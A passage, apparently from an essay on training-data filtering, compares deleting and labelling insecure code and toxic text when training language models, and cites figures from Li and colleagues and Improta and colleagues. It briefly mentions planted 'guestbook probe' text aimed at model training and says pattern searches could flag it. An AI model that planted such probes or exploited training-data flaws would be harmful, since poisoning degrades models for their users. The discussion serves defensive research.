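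Filtering out attack text might well prevent a model from learning how to exploit a particular flaw, because that is precise knowledge. Writing insecure code by default is more of a tendency. Cleaning the data reduced that tendency in Improta and colleagues' experiment, but they applied no later correction, and Li and colleagues' clean model also behaved better when no correction was applied. A fair comparison would give the code models trained on cleaned and uncleaned data the same security training, then test which one writes safer programs.

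Labelling bad examples is an alternative to deleting them. Li and colleagues tested two earlier methods that attach a toxicity label to each training text and then ask the model for non-toxic output. These methods reduced toxicity from 41.4 to 22.0 and 19.0 on the test in the table, but only from 31.2 to 28.3 and 30.1 on the second test. For vulnerable code, the label could come from a later fix in the project's history, which would show the model both versions and which one to prefer. This wouldn't work for a guestbook probe, but a pattern search could mark the probe as text that doesn't belong to the page.
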